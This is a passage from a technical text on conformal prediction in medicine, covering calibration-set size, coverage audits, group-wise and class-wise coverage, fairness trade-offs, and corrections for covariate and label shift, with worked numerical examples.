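The calculation is old, but common conformal prediction software has generally offered the marginal guarantee. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) provides Python code that adds the stronger guarantee to existing libraries such as MAPIE. The code is for engineers who replace slow simulations with fast approximate models, for example in aircraft design, where each labelled case may be expensive. The user enters a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the code finds the lowest rank for the threshold that satisfies both.

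Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues simulated ordinary conformal predictors with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target. About 46% of the predictors had coverage below 90%, and about 10% had coverage below 86%. Their correction moves the whole distribution of coverage upward, which widens the intervals. They suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence if the intervals become too wide to use. Their method can also calculate the coverage that an already calibrated predictor reaches with 95% confidence. This helps in judging a supplier's claim, because it requires only n, k and the independence assumption.

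*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) proposes a similar method, the *small-sample Beta correction*. An additional version is for users who will judge the system on a limited number of future cases. Even if long-run coverage is exactly 90%, observed coverage over the next 100 patients could be 86% or 94% by chance. This version allows for chance variation in both the calibration set and the future cases.

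Zwart tested the new correction in a million simulations, each with 100 calibration cases and 100 future cases. The target was 90% observed coverage with at most a 10% chance of falling short. The ordinary threshold fell short 41% of the time and the corrected one 9.6%. An older correction, based on a worst-case bound like the one behind Vovk's simple formula, fell short only 0.04% of the time, which is far more cautious than the target required. On Tox21, a collection of chemical toxicity tests with two possible answers, the average set contained 1.41 answers with the ordinary threshold, 1.54 with the new correction and 1.78 with the older one.

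*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives new proofs that split conformal prediction can offer this guarantee, and reports that full conformal prediction cannot without stronger assumptions. This is another reason to prefer the split method when a contract specifies a minimum coverage. The guarantee still applies only to average coverage across patients. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) extends the two-part form to coverage at individual inputs, but its bounds only limit how often coverage can be poor, so it could still be poor for a particular patient.

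Every case added to the calibration set is one fewer for training. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this trade-off through the expected length of the interval, which depends on both the model's errors and the accuracy of the threshold. A team with 100,000 labelled cases can set aside a few thousand with almost no harm to the model, but the choice is harder for a team with 300, particularly since it also needs cases for an audit.

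### Auditing coverage on fresh cases

An audit measures the finished system's coverage on labelled cases that were not used for training, tuning or calibration. The auditor keeps the threshold fixed and counts how many prediction sets contain the true answer. Reusing the calibration cases would be uninformative, because the threshold is chosen so that a fixed number of them score at or below it. With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, the result would always be 451 out of 500, however poorly the system performs on new patients.

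Suppose the skin-lesion classifier's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 440 of 500 fresh photographs, or 88%. If the photographs are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, which the *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses to find the range of true coverage levels compatible with the count. Its lower end is the coverage at which 440 or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the coverage at which 440 or fewer would have that probability. Here the 95% confidence interval is 84.8% to 90.7%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues prefer this interval because the usual approximation is unreliable when coverage is close to 100%.

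The hospital therefore can't conclude that coverage is at least 90%, or that it is lower. The result doesn't suggest an error in the calibration either. If the calibration set also had 500 cases, its random draw and the audit's each contribute a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The combined standard deviation is 1.9 points, so 88% is only about one standard deviation below the target. A result below about 86% would be a good reason to look for a fault.

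To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, the hospital can accept no more than 38 misses among the 500 cases, an observed coverage of at least 92.4%. A system with a true coverage of exactly 90% would pass this test only about 4% of the time, so a supplier who has to pass it should calibrate for a level above 90%.

The smallest audit that could demonstrate 90% coverage with 95% confidence has 29 cases and no misses. The tolerance limit requires the same number because the calculation is the same. In calibration, the developer chooses how many scores may exceed the threshold and then finds the threshold, while in an audit the threshold is already fixed and the auditor counts the misses. Vovk notes this similarity to the standard error estimate from held-out data. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) compares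 the two approaches for control engineers, who use binomial intervals to certify that a system is statistically safe.

An audit describes the population and period that its cases come from, so detecting drift after release requires continued monitoring.

### Set sizes and wrong single answers

An audit should also report how large the sets are and what share of them contain a single answer. People will often act on a single answer without further checks, so the auditor should count how many of these answers are wrong.

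In Zwart's audit of one Tox21 test, 76.8% of the prediction sets contained one answer and 23.2% contained both. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all the errors were in single-answer sets. These errors made up 8.1% of all cases, so coverage was 91.9%, but the error rate among single-answer sets was 10.5% (8.1/76.8).

This gap grows as the system gives fewer single answers. With two possible answers, no empty sets and 90% coverage, if half the sets contain one answer, then 20% of those single answers are wrong. A user who reads "90% coverage" as "single answers are right 90% of the time" would expect only 10% to be wrong.

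Zwart recommends a table that counts the cases for each combination of prediction set and true answer. With two possible answers, A and B, the set can be A, B, both or empty, so the table has eight cells. The auditor can use these counts to calculate coverage, the share of cases left undecided and the share of wrong single answers, each with a Clopper–Pearson interval.

The table also shows whether uncertain cases get both answers or none. Suppose the score is one minus the model's probability for an answer, and each answer has its own threshold. If the thresholds add up to more than one, some cases can get both answers but none can get an empty set. If they add up to less than one, some cases can get an empty set but none can get both answers. For example, with thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, the set includes A if its probability is at least 0.3 and B if its probability is at least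 0.4, so a 50–50 case gets both. If a better model lowers the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.3, the same case gets neither. A clinic whose procedures assume two answers for doubtful cases should check this after every update.

If there are no cases to spare for an audit, Zwart suggests leaving out one calibration case at a time, recomputing the threshold from the rest and recording the prediction set for the omitted case. On the same Tox21 test, this method gave wrong single answers in 8.5% of all cases, close to the 8.1% from the independent audit. Zwart recommends it only for planning, because the results for different cases are not independent and have no exact guarantee.

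### Common faults in handling the data

The developers may have tuned the model on the calibration set, for instance to decide when to stop training or which model to keep. Like training on those cases, this makes the threshold too low. If tuning makes normally distributed calibration errors 10% smaller than the errors on new cases, a 90% target gives only about 86% coverage. An auditor can detect this by comparing the scores of the calibration cases with those of the fresh cases, which will tend to be higher. The same problem arises if developers try many nonconformity scores on the calibration set and keep the one that gives the smallest sets, so both kinds of tuning should be done on separate data.

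Another mistake is to count several images of one patient as separate cases. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 500 images from 50 patients, and each patient's ten images are nearly identical. The calibration set then contains little more information than 50 independent images, so the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.04, not the 0.013 expected from 500 independent images. An audit that counts images the same way will produce a binomial interval that is too narrow. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the Beta distribution as the benchmark for independent data and measures how far the actual distribution of coverage departs from it in other settings.

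The error is worse if images of the same patient appear in both the training and calibration sets. The model may recognize features peculiar to that patient, which lowers the calibration scores and makes the threshold too low for new patients. A random split of the images can hide this because the audit set will contain the same patients. The auditor should split the data again by patient, retrain, recalibrate and compare the results. If coverage was near 90% with the random split but the original threshold covers far fewer images from new patients, shared patients are a likely cause. The simplest remedy is to keep all of a patient's images in one part of the data and use one image per patient for calibration and audit. The colon-tissue experiment counted patches, so its results describe coverage for new patches rather than new patients.

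Developers may also choose α after seeing the results. A team might try targets from 80% to 99% on its audit data, then report the setting with small prediction sets and good observed coverage. That setting may look good partly by luck. If 20 inadequate settings each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Results from the same audit cases are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%. For this reason, Zwart limits his exact guarantees to settings and error rates declared in advance.

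If a report gives results for only one unusual level, such as α = 0.13, the reader should ask how the team chose it. If the team chose it from the audit results, coverage on new cases will tend to be lower than in the audit. The team can avoid this by choosing α on tuning data and recording it before opening the audit set. If it must compare several settings on the audit data, it can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With ten settings, for example, each must pass at 99.5% confidence.

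## Getting coverage for particular groups

Suppose the hospital that forecasts operating times has calibrated its intervals for 90% coverage, and its next 1,000 operations consist of 790 planned ones and 210 emergencies. The intervals contain the true time for 774 of the planned operations (98%) and 126 of the emergencies (60%). Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but 84 of the 100 misses are emergencies.

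This can happen if the model makes larger errors on emergencies. Say the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes for planned operations and 13.8 for emergencies. With absolute residuals as scores, overall coverage reaches 90% when every operation gets a margin of 11.6 minutes. Reaching 90% in each group requires a margin of 8.2 minutes for planned operations and 22.7 for emergencies.

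The problem is harder to notice in a rarer group. If emergencies were 5% of operations, their coverage could be 60% while coverage for the rest was 91.6%. In general, a group with a share p of all cases can have coverage as low as 1 − α/p. If p is no larger than α, the group can have no coverage at all, like the 10% group in the earlier example from Angelopoulos and Bates.

### Reading an average as a personal guarantee

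Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists mistakes she found in papers that apply conformal prediction to medicine. The first is claiming that the method measures uncertainty for each individual. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that calls for medical AI to give reliable advice to every patient and recommends conformal prediction as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". A doctor who believes this would tell an emergency patient that the interval has a 90% chance of being right, when the chance for emergency patients might be 60%.

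Because the prediction set depends on the patient's own data, people understandably but mistakenly think that coverage holds for that patient's particular input, as Hullman explains.

Her other examples include papers that describe the nonconformity score as if it detected unusual patients, and papers that imply that a method can keep its coverage in a changed population without further assumptions. She also criticizes sceptics who dismiss all conformal prediction because the simplest version guarantees only average coverage, even though other versions can guarantee coverage for chosen groups or classes.

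### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a distribution-free method can't guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous input and still give useful sets. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) state the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*: any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every such value.

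The reason is that the data contain no other patient with exactly the same measurements. Operations might take 1,000 minutes for patients in a tiny range of inputs around the new patient's. If the range is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly include nobody from it, so they look the same whether or not operations in that range take 1,000 minutes. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every distribution must allow for this possibility, so its interval must include 1,000 minutes about 90% of the time, even when operations in that range take the usual time. The same argument works for 10,000 minutes or any other number, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

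For a classifier, the argument means that each possible diagnosis must have at least a 90% chance of being in the set. With twelve diagnoses, the average set would contain at least 10.8 of them.

The result doesn't apply to input values that recur, such as the ward a patient is in, because a hospital can collect many cases with the same value. Statisticians can also approach coverage at each input as the data grow if they assume the distribution changes smoothly, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

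Barber and colleagues show that it doesn't help much to require coverage only for groups above a minimum size. If the target is 95% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population, a method can do essentially no better than ordinary intervals with 99.5% overall coverage. With normally distributed errors, these are about 43% wider than 95% intervals, and the difference can be much larger if extreme errors are more common.

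Requiring coverage for every possible group is so demanding because the groups include arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients, such as one that happens to contain most of the misses. A patient has little reason to care about such a group. Barber and colleagues therefore consider guarantees for a restricted set of groups that the developer defines in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35.

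### Separate calibration for each group or class

*Mondrian conformal prediction*, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, divides the calibration cases into non-overlapping groups and calculates a separate threshold for each. Within a group, the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, so the usual proof applies and each group gets at least 90% coverage. The hospital would use one threshold for planned operations and another for emergencies.

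The groups can also be defined by the correct answer, such as all patients with melanoma. A new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, so the developer compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with a threshold specific to that diagnosis. If the threshold for melanoma is 0.9, the set includes melanoma whenever its probability is at least 0.10. The ambiguous photograph in the earlier example had a melanoma probability of 0.15, so its set would now include melanoma. At a 90% target, at least 90% of patients with melanoma will get a set that includes it, again averaging over calibration sets.

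The drawback is that each threshold depends only on the calibration cases in its own group. With 2,000 calibration cases split equally among 20 groups, each group has 100 cases, so each has a 5.5% chance of coverage below 85%. The chance that at least one group falls below 85% is about 68%. Groups with fewer than nine calibration cases get sets that contain every possible answer.

Calibrating many groups separately can therefore make the sets too large to be useful. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) describes a group that already had about 95% coverage with a single shared threshold. With a sample size of 200, exhaustive calibration by group raised its coverage to 100% but increased the average set size from 3.15 to 6.0 labels. The paper's method, which identifies groups with low coverage and adjusts only for those, kept the average at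 3.15.

### Pooling rare classes

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) calibrate common diagnoses separately and pool rare ones with related diagnoses. Rheumatic chorea, for example, has only three calibration patients, so its threshold comes from all 32 patients with related circulatory diseases. Two related diagnoses, with 12 and 17 patients, keep their own thresholds. The developer sets the minimum number of patients a diagnosis needs for its own threshold, which is ten in this example.

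They tested this on hospital admission notes from an intensive care unit in Boston, using a model that predicts the patient's main diagnosis at discharge. The hardest of their three data sets had 1,054 possible diagnoses and only 1,000 calibration cases. These are its averages over 50 repetitions with a 90% coverage target. The coverage figures weight every diagnosis equally, however rare.

| Calibration | Coverage, all diagnoses | Coverage, 10 or more calibration cases | Coverage, fewer than 10 | Labels per set |
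|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 61.7% | 98.2% | 79.3% | 27.9 |
| Separate for each diagnosis | 23.7% | 92.6% | 62.6% | 21.4 |
| Rare diagnoses pooled by severity | 64.0% | 92.6% | 80.6% | 33.9 |
| Rare diagnoses pooled by body system | 67.0% | 92.6% | 82.6% | 67.8 |

Separate calibration had the lowest coverage because only about 313 of the diagnoses appeared in the calibration data, and the software never included the others in a set. The standard rule would have put the roughly 740 missing diagnoses in every set, which would satisfy the guarantee but make the sets useless to a doctor.

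Pooling by body system improved coverage for rare diagnoses, but coverage was still well below 90%, and the prediction sets were more than twice as large as with a shared threshold. The pooled threshold also doesn't guarantee coverage for rheumatic chorea specifically. It guarantees coverage only on average across the pool, and the more common diagnoses contribute most to that average.

An older method, from Ding and colleagues in 2023, pools classes with similar nonconformity scores instead of using medical knowledge. It performed almost exactly like the shared threshold here, because most diagnoses had too few cases to be assigned to a pool. A simpler procedure with no guarantee did about as well as pooling by severity. It rescaled the model's probabilities and added diagnoses until their total probability reached 90%, which gave 64.5% coverage with 34.6 labels per set. Calibration by medical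 category therefore seems worth trying, but it can't make up for having too few cases of rare diagnoses.

### Many overlapping groups

A hospital may want 90% coverage for women, for patients over 70 and for emergency patients. A patient can belong to all three groups, so Mondrian calibration would need a separate threshold for every combination. Two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so 1,000 calibration cases would provide an average of only 25 patients for each.

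Barber and colleagues suggest calculating a threshold for each group and giving each patient the largest one that applies to them. This can make the intervals much too wide. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead uses quantile regression on the nonconformity scores to fit all the groups together.

Computing an ordinary conformal threshold is a simple quantile regression, with the same kind of penalty as in conformalized quantile regression. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which a calibration score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls below.

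Gibbs and colleagues let the threshold vary with group membership:

q(x) = β₀ + β₁ × (woman) + β₂ × (over 70) + β₃ × (emergency).

Each bracket equals one if the patient belongs to the group and zero otherwise. If β₀ = 8, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 12 minutes, a 75-year-old woman having an emergency operation gets a margin of 24 minutes, while a 40-year-old man having a planned operation gets 8.

To see why this gives each group its coverage, suppose the calibration data include 100 emergencies, with 10 of their scores above the fitted thresholds and 90 below. Raising β₃ slightly would reduce the loss by 0.9 per unit for each of the 10 and increase it by 0.1 per unit for each of the 90, so the two changes would cancel at 9 per unit. If more than 10 scores were above the thresholds, raising β₃ would reduce the total loss, so the fit could still be improved. The same balance must hold for every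 group in the formula at once, even if the groups overlap.

The guarantee holds only if the fit also includes the new patient. For each candidate answer, the method adds the patient's score to the calibration scores, refits the thresholds and includes the answer in the prediction set if that score is no larger than the patient's threshold. Gibbs and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids refitting for every candidate, and they provide a Python package, `conditionalconformal`.

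If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, coverage in each group G is at least 1 − α. If the scores also have a continuous distribution, it is at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. With five groups, 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage for a group with a 20% share is between 90% and 92.5%. With 20 groups and a 5% share, the upper limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out very large sets. A version that randomizes the sets gives exactly 90%.

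Jung and colleagues earlier used quantile regression without adding the new patient. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, that method's coverage was noticeably low when the number of terms in the formula was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases. The coverage of their own method stayed close to the target.

Gibbs and colleagues also predicted violent crime rates in US communities, using 650 communities for calibration. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall, but not when they weighted the communities by the percentage of residents from each of four racial groups. Their method reached 90% under all four weightings.

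The guarantee applies only to the groups in the formula. Coverage for women and for patients over 70 doesn't guarantee coverage for women over 70 unless the developer adds that group too. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups that depend on the answer as well as the input, such as women with melanoma.

### A skin-lesion model across patient groups

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) uses prediction sets to compare how a skin-lesion classifier performs across age, sex and ethnicity. Google's Derm Foundation model, already trained on many skin images, turned each image into a list of numbers, from which a smaller neural network predicted the diagnosis. The coverage target was 80%.

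| | ISIC 2019 | ASAN |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Mostly white | Asian |
| Possible diagnoses | 8 | 12 |
| Calibration images | 1,488 | 985 |
| Test images | 4,654 | 1,274 |
| Accuracy of the single answer | 70.3% | 68.8% |
| Size of most prediction sets | One or two labels | Several labels |
| True diagnosis among the top two in the set | 80–100% | About 70–90% |

The ranges in the last row are for individual diagnoses. For ISIC, Bhattacharyya and colleagues report the same range for patients under 30, between 30 and 60, and over 60. They say observed coverage matched the target in each collection as a whole, but they don't give coverage or average set size by age group or sex. ASAN has no data on age or sex.

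The top-two figures are also difficult to reconcile with an 80% target. A case counts toward them only if the true diagnosis is in the prediction set, so they can't exceed coverage. If they were between 80% and 100% for every diagnosis and age group, overall coverage would normally be well above 80%.

The comparison by ethnicity is weak because the two collections come from different hospitals and have different lists of diagnoses. Each also had its own calibration set, so the method guarantees similar coverage in both, whether or not the model works equally well for white and Asian patients. The larger prediction sets for ASAN could reflect its longer list of diagnoses.

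The study therefore doesn't show whether coverage is equal across patient groups, although its authors present conformal prediction as a fairness measure. They also claim that it gives "an uncertainty score for each individual", which is close to the misreading that Hullman describes. A better test would report the number of patients, the coverage and the average set size for each group. Each group would also need enough patients for a precise estimate. If the prediction sets contained the true label for 48 of 60 patients, the estimated coverage would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 89%.

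### Whether equal coverage is fair

Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness in 2020. The argument is that a 90% guarantee should mean the same thing for everyone. If a model's predictions are less accurate for one group, a separate threshold for that group produces larger sets, which show a doctor that the predictions are less certain. With a shared threshold, the group's sets miss the true answer too often, and the doctor can't see the added uncertainty from their size.

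Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, object that coverage isn't an outcome that people experience. A set of six diagnoses may be less useful than a set of two, even if both come with 90% coverage. Group-wise calibration usually makes sets larger for the group that the model already finds harder and smaller for the easier one. The gaps between the highest and lowest group in their three tasks were as follows:

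| Task and groups | Coverage gap, shared threshold | Coverage gap, separate thresholds | Set-size gap, shared threshold | Set-size gap, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photographs, by age | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 labels | 3.16 labels |
| Occupation from biographies, by gender | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 labels | 0.43 labels |
| Emotion from speech, by gender | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 labels | 0.71 labels |

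In trials with people, Cresswell and colleagues found that separate thresholds also made the benefit of the sets less equal, and they recommend aiming for equal set sizes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Procedure*, using language models in place of people. As a compromise, they favour pooling labels of similar difficulty and using the same thresholds for every protected group.

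But equal set sizes can also be unfair. The hospital's original intervals had the same width for every operation and missed the true time in 40% of emergencies, so anyone using them to book operating rooms would have been misled mostly about emergencies. *FedCF* (2025) describes a less strict alternative, Conformal Fairness, which keeps the coverage gap between groups below a limit the user chooses.

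Coverage for each group seems more important when the set triggers an action directly, such as ruling out melanoma or reserving an operating room, while set size matters more when a person has to choose one answer from the set. Calibration alone can only improve one at the expense of the other. If the hospital improved its model with more data on emergency operations, it could give emergency patients narrower intervals and still cover 90% of them.

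## Correcting for a change in the population

Prediction sets that were calibrated correctly can still fall short of their coverage target when a hospital uses them on patients unlike those in the calibration set. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, each with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on patients from the original data, but between 21% and 25% on patients from a different hospital.

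The original data describe 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, of whom 62.5% had kidney disease. Eniolade trained the models on 279 of them, calibrated on 60 and tested on 61. The second cohort had 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, of whom 23 (23.7%) had the disease. Their records come from a small public sample of a hospital database. The publisher released the sample for developing software, so Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test and not a validation.

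| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Answers per set, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 0.99 |

The size of the prediction sets gave doctors little warning of errors. Four of the models gave a single answer for at least 80% of the Boston patients, and most of those answers were wrong. Only gradient boosting returned many empty sets, for 53% of patients. Logistic regression gave a single answer for every patient and was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had the disease, so it probably diagnosed everyone as ill.

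The correction depends on what changed. Under *covariate shift*, some kinds of patient become more or less common, but patients with the same measurements have the same chance of disease as before. Under *label shift*, the disease becomes more or less common, but the range of measurements among sick patients stays the same, as does the range among healthy patients. Under *concept shift*, the relation between the measurements and the disease changes.

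The lower disease rate in Boston suggests label shift, but label shift can explain only a little of the lost coverage. In Vellore, the random forest's prediction sets left out the right answer for 2 of the 61 test patients. Even if both were healthy, the sets would have covered 21 of 23 healthy patients and all 38 sick ones, which would still give about 93% coverage at Boston's disease rate.

A bigger problem was that the Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite and several urine tests. Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. In Vellore, the models ranked every sick patient above every healthy one. In Boston, they ranked the sick patient higher in only 48% to 58% of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, about as often as guessing would. The models' outputs were almost unrelated to the disease there, so concept shift seems likely, perhaps together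 with the other two kinds. Weighting the Vellore patients differently could not have fixed this.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Covariate shift is easier to correct. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas introduced *weighted conformal prediction* for this purpose in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Let p(x) be the density of an input x in the calibration population and q(x) its density in deployment. The weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how many times more common the input has become. The method works as follows:

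1. Train the model and compute the calibration scores as usual.
2. Give each calibration case the weight w(xᵢ).
3. Give the new case its own weight, w(x), and treat its unknown score as infinite.
4. Divide every weight by the total of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to one.
5. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up their shares. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α.

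Without a shift, every weight is one and every share is 1/(n + 1), so step 5 gives the ordinary threshold. If the new case's share is greater than α, no calibration score brings the sum to 1 − α, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. For example, if the calibration weights total 100 and α = 0.1, this happens when the new case's weight is above about 11. Including every answer is reasonable when the calibration set has very few patients like the new one.

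The proof modifies the rank argument for exchangeable cases. Suppose we have all n + 1 cases but don't know which one is new. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the likelihood that case i is new includes the density q(xᵢ) for that case and p for all the others. These densities multiply to w(xᵢ) times the product of p over all n + 1 cases, which is the same whichever case is new. The probability that case i is new is therefore proportional to w(xᵢ). The distribution of the answer given the input cancels out because it is the same in both populations.

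### A worked example

Suppose half of a hospital's calibration patients are over 65, but 80% of its patients after release are. With the ordinary threshold, coverage is 82% for older patients and 98% for younger ones. This averages 90% in the calibration population, but in deployment it is only

0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 98% = 85.2%.

Older patients get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and younger ones get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In a calibration set of 100 patients, nine older patients and one younger patient have scores above the threshold. Their weights add up to 9 × 1.6 + 0.4 = 14.8 out of a total of 100, which matches the 14.8% miss rate in deployment.

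The threshold therefore has to rise. For a new patient over 65, the total weight is 101.6, and a tenth of this is 10.16. Subtracting the new patient's own weight of 1.6 leaves at most 8.56 for calibration scores above the threshold. That is enough for five older patients and one younger one.

Weighting corrects only the average coverage across all patients. If the higher threshold covers nearly all younger patients, coverage for older patients will be about 88%. A hospital that knows age is the only thing that changed could calibrate the two age groups separately and get 90% coverage in each, whatever the mix of ages. Weighting is more useful when many inputs change at once and there are too many combinations to calibrate separately.

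It also makes the threshold less stable, because a few heavily weighted cases can determine it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* measures this with an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example this is 100²/136, so the 100 cases count as about 74. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets rises from 3.0 to about 3.4 percentage points. A larger shift reduces the effective number of cases much more. If older patients were 5% of 1,000 calibration cases but became 80% of patients, the 1,000 cases would count as only about 78.

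### Estimating the weights

A hospital rarely knows p(x) and q(x), but it can estimate their ratio without new diagnoses. It mixes the calibration inputs with an equal number of unlabelled inputs from deployment and trains a classifier to tell which population each one came from. If the classifier gives a probability r that an input came from deployment, the weight is r/(1 − r). In the example, an older patient in the mixed data came from deployment with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.615. This gives a weight of 0.615/0.385, or about 1.6, which matches the correct weight of 0.8/0.5.

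*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* tests both versions on data about the noise from airfoils, which are wing-shaped sections. The experimenters resampled the test cases to make some inputs more common, so they knew the true weights. Average coverage for a 90% target was as follows:

| Method | Test data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary | Shifted | 82.2% |
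| Weighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

Estimated weights worked as well as the true ones here, but the conditions were favourable because the resampling didn't change how noise depended on the input, and every shifted case came from the same kind of data as the calibration cases.

### When weighting fails

Weights are harder to estimate for complex inputs, such as recordings of brain activity. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared weighted and ordinary conformal prediction on electroencephalograms (EEGs) in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*. They used two tasks, classifying events into six types and separating normal from abnormal recordings. In both tasks, weighting gave almost the same coverage as the ordinary method at every target level. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty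 of estimating densities for inputs with many dimensions.

They split the data in two ways, at random and by patient. With the split by patient, every test patient was new. All four methods they tried then fell well short of the target on the six-event task, and the results varied greatly between training runs. The shortfall was smaller on the simpler task. The same event may look different in new patients' recordings, so even perfect weights might not have been enough to reach the target.

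The results for the random division are hard to trust. On the six-event task, ordinary conformal prediction had only 53% coverage for an 80% target. A random division makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so a shift can't explain the shortfall. A fault in the code or the data handling seems more likely. Chatterjee and colleagues report 87% coverage for a method that calibrates on each recording's nearest neighbours, with 1.22 labels per set compared with 0.90 for the ordinary method. But until the low baseline is explained, the comparison is weak evidence that using neighbours helps.

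Angelopoulos and colleagues trace this kind of weighting by distance, called *localized conformal prediction*, to a 2023 paper by Guan. It is designed to address uneven coverage within a population and does not by itself correct for a change to a new population.

Weighting also needs overlap between the populations. If a hospital calibrates only on adults and then treats children, p(x) is zero for a child and the weight is infinite. The adults' scores provide no direct evidence about the model's errors on children. A classifier trained to estimate weights may still give a large but finite weight, so the software can produce a normal-looking interval with no valid guarantee. To detect this, the hospital can check the largest weights and the effective sample size. It can also set the model to withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients, as one sepsis model does.

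Weighting does not correct for a pure concept shift. Suppose a new surgical technique makes the same operations on the same kinds of patient take longer. The inputs have the same distribution as before, so every weight is one, but the old residuals are too small.

Badly estimated weights can do harm even when the population has not changed, because the weighted method then loses the coverage guarantee that ordinary conformal prediction would keep.

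### When the classes change in frequency

Label shift is often a reasonable assumption in medicine, where a disease causes the symptoms that a model uses as inputs. During an epidemic the disease becomes more common, but patients who have it may show much the same symptoms as before. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) adapt the weighted method by giving each case with label y the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y), where p(y) and q(y) are the shares of class y in calibration and deployment.

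The new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, so the method computes a threshold for each candidate diagnosis, giving the new patient that diagnosis's weight. It includes a diagnosis in the prediction set if its score is no larger than its threshold.

A hospital can again estimate the weights from unlabelled cases, using a method called *black box shift estimation*. Suppose its classifier predicts melanoma for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. In deployment it predicts melanoma for 24% of all patients. If q is the true share with melanoma, then

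0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.24,

so q = 0.2. If melanoma made up 10% of the calibration cases, its weight is 2, and the weight of everything else is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. This is easier than estimating weights for covariate shift, because it needs one number per class instead of a function of many inputs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on wine samples in three quality classes. They changed the class shares from 10%, 40% and 50% in the calibration data to 40%, 50% and 10% in the test data. Coverage fell clearly short of the target with ordinary conformal prediction, came close to it with the true weights, and was slightly lower with estimated weights. The guarantee is exact only with the true weights; with estimated weights, it holds in the limit as the data used to estimate them grow.

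Mondrian calibration by class avoids this weakness. If every class has at least 90% coverage, average coverage is also at least 90%, however common melanoma becomes. The hospital doesn't need to estimate weights and gets an exact guarantee for a finite sample. For a two-class problem like kidney disease, calibrating each class separately seems the better first choice. Weighting makes more sense when there are dozens of classes and few examples of each.

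### How much coverage a change can cost

All these corrections require the user to know what kind of change has occurred. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, instead prove a limit on the loss of coverage from any change at all:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

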